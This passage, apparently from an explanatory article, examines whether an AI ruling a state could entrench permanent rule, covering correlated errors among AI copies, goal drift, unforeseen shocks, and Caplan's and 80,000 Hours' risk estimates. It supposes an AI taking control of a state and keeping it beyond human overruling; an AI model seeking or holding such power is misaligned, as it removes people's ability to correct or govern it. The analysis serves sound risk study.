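A majority vote among an AI's copies protects it only from errors that the copies make independently. Suppose each copy misjudges 1% of situations at random, and all of them also misjudge the same one situation in a thousand. With enough copies, the random errors almost never change the result, but the vote still gets that one situation in a thousand wrong because every copy makes the same mistake.

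Finnveden and his co-authors would look for such flaws by testing AI systems in simulated crises and inspecting their internal workings. This should catch many of them, but if the testers are copies of the system they are testing, they may have the same blind spots. The researchers are also uncertain about computer security, since a single hack might cause worldwide problems if power were sufficiently centralised. Human regimes also make terrible mistakes, as when Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin eventually died and his successors abandoned some of his policies, whereas a ruler that never died would keep its blind spots until it found them or they destroyed it.

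A different danger is that the AI's goals could drift. An AI with orders to keep the hospitals running would have to decide what those orders meant in a world where nobody got ill. AI systems that think hard about ethics might also reach similar conclusions wherever they started. In that case, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, only rulers that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could keep whatever goals they began with. Drift would matter a great deal to the founders, but it might not free anyone, since the nurse would still live under an AI that no human could overrule. It would endanger the regime mainly if copies of the AI developed different goals and fought, or if the AI came to want people to govern themselves.

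Unforeseen shocks are the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can list them. Spreading copies of the AI across the world would help it survive local disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the risk of natural disasters causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 this century, and machines should be hardier than people. But the estimate doesn't cover accidents, wars or failures peculiar to a society run by AI, and there is no record of these to learn from. Even a hundred peaceful years would not show that the next thousand were safe, because a regime with a 3% yearly chance of collapse would still have about a 5% chance of lasting a century.

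### What the published estimates rest on

In 2008 Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world ends up as a single country, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about world government. For a world with cheap genetic screening for personality, he gave 3% if parents remained free to choose and 10% if governments regulated the screening extensively. He gave no estimate for a world with advanced AI or better surveillance.

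80,000 Hours, probably writing in 2024, estimated the risk of permanent rule over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gave a 25% chance that technology would make such rule possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group would then try to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt would succeed. The product is about 0.3%. If only the last guess were raised to 50%, the product would be about 3%.

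80,000 Hours' estimated risk of 0.3% per century adds up to about 3% over a thousand years. Its similarity to Caplan's 5% means little, because Caplan estimated the chance of a world government, while 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. Caplan said his answer involved guesswork, and 80,000 Hours says that little has been written about the subject and that it could easily change its views.

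Adapting the 80,000 Hours calculation to a ruling AI would require replacing the chance that a human leader tries to entrench his rule with the chance that an AI gains control of a state and wants to keep it. Past dictators provide some evidence about what human leaders want, but almost none about what an AI would want.
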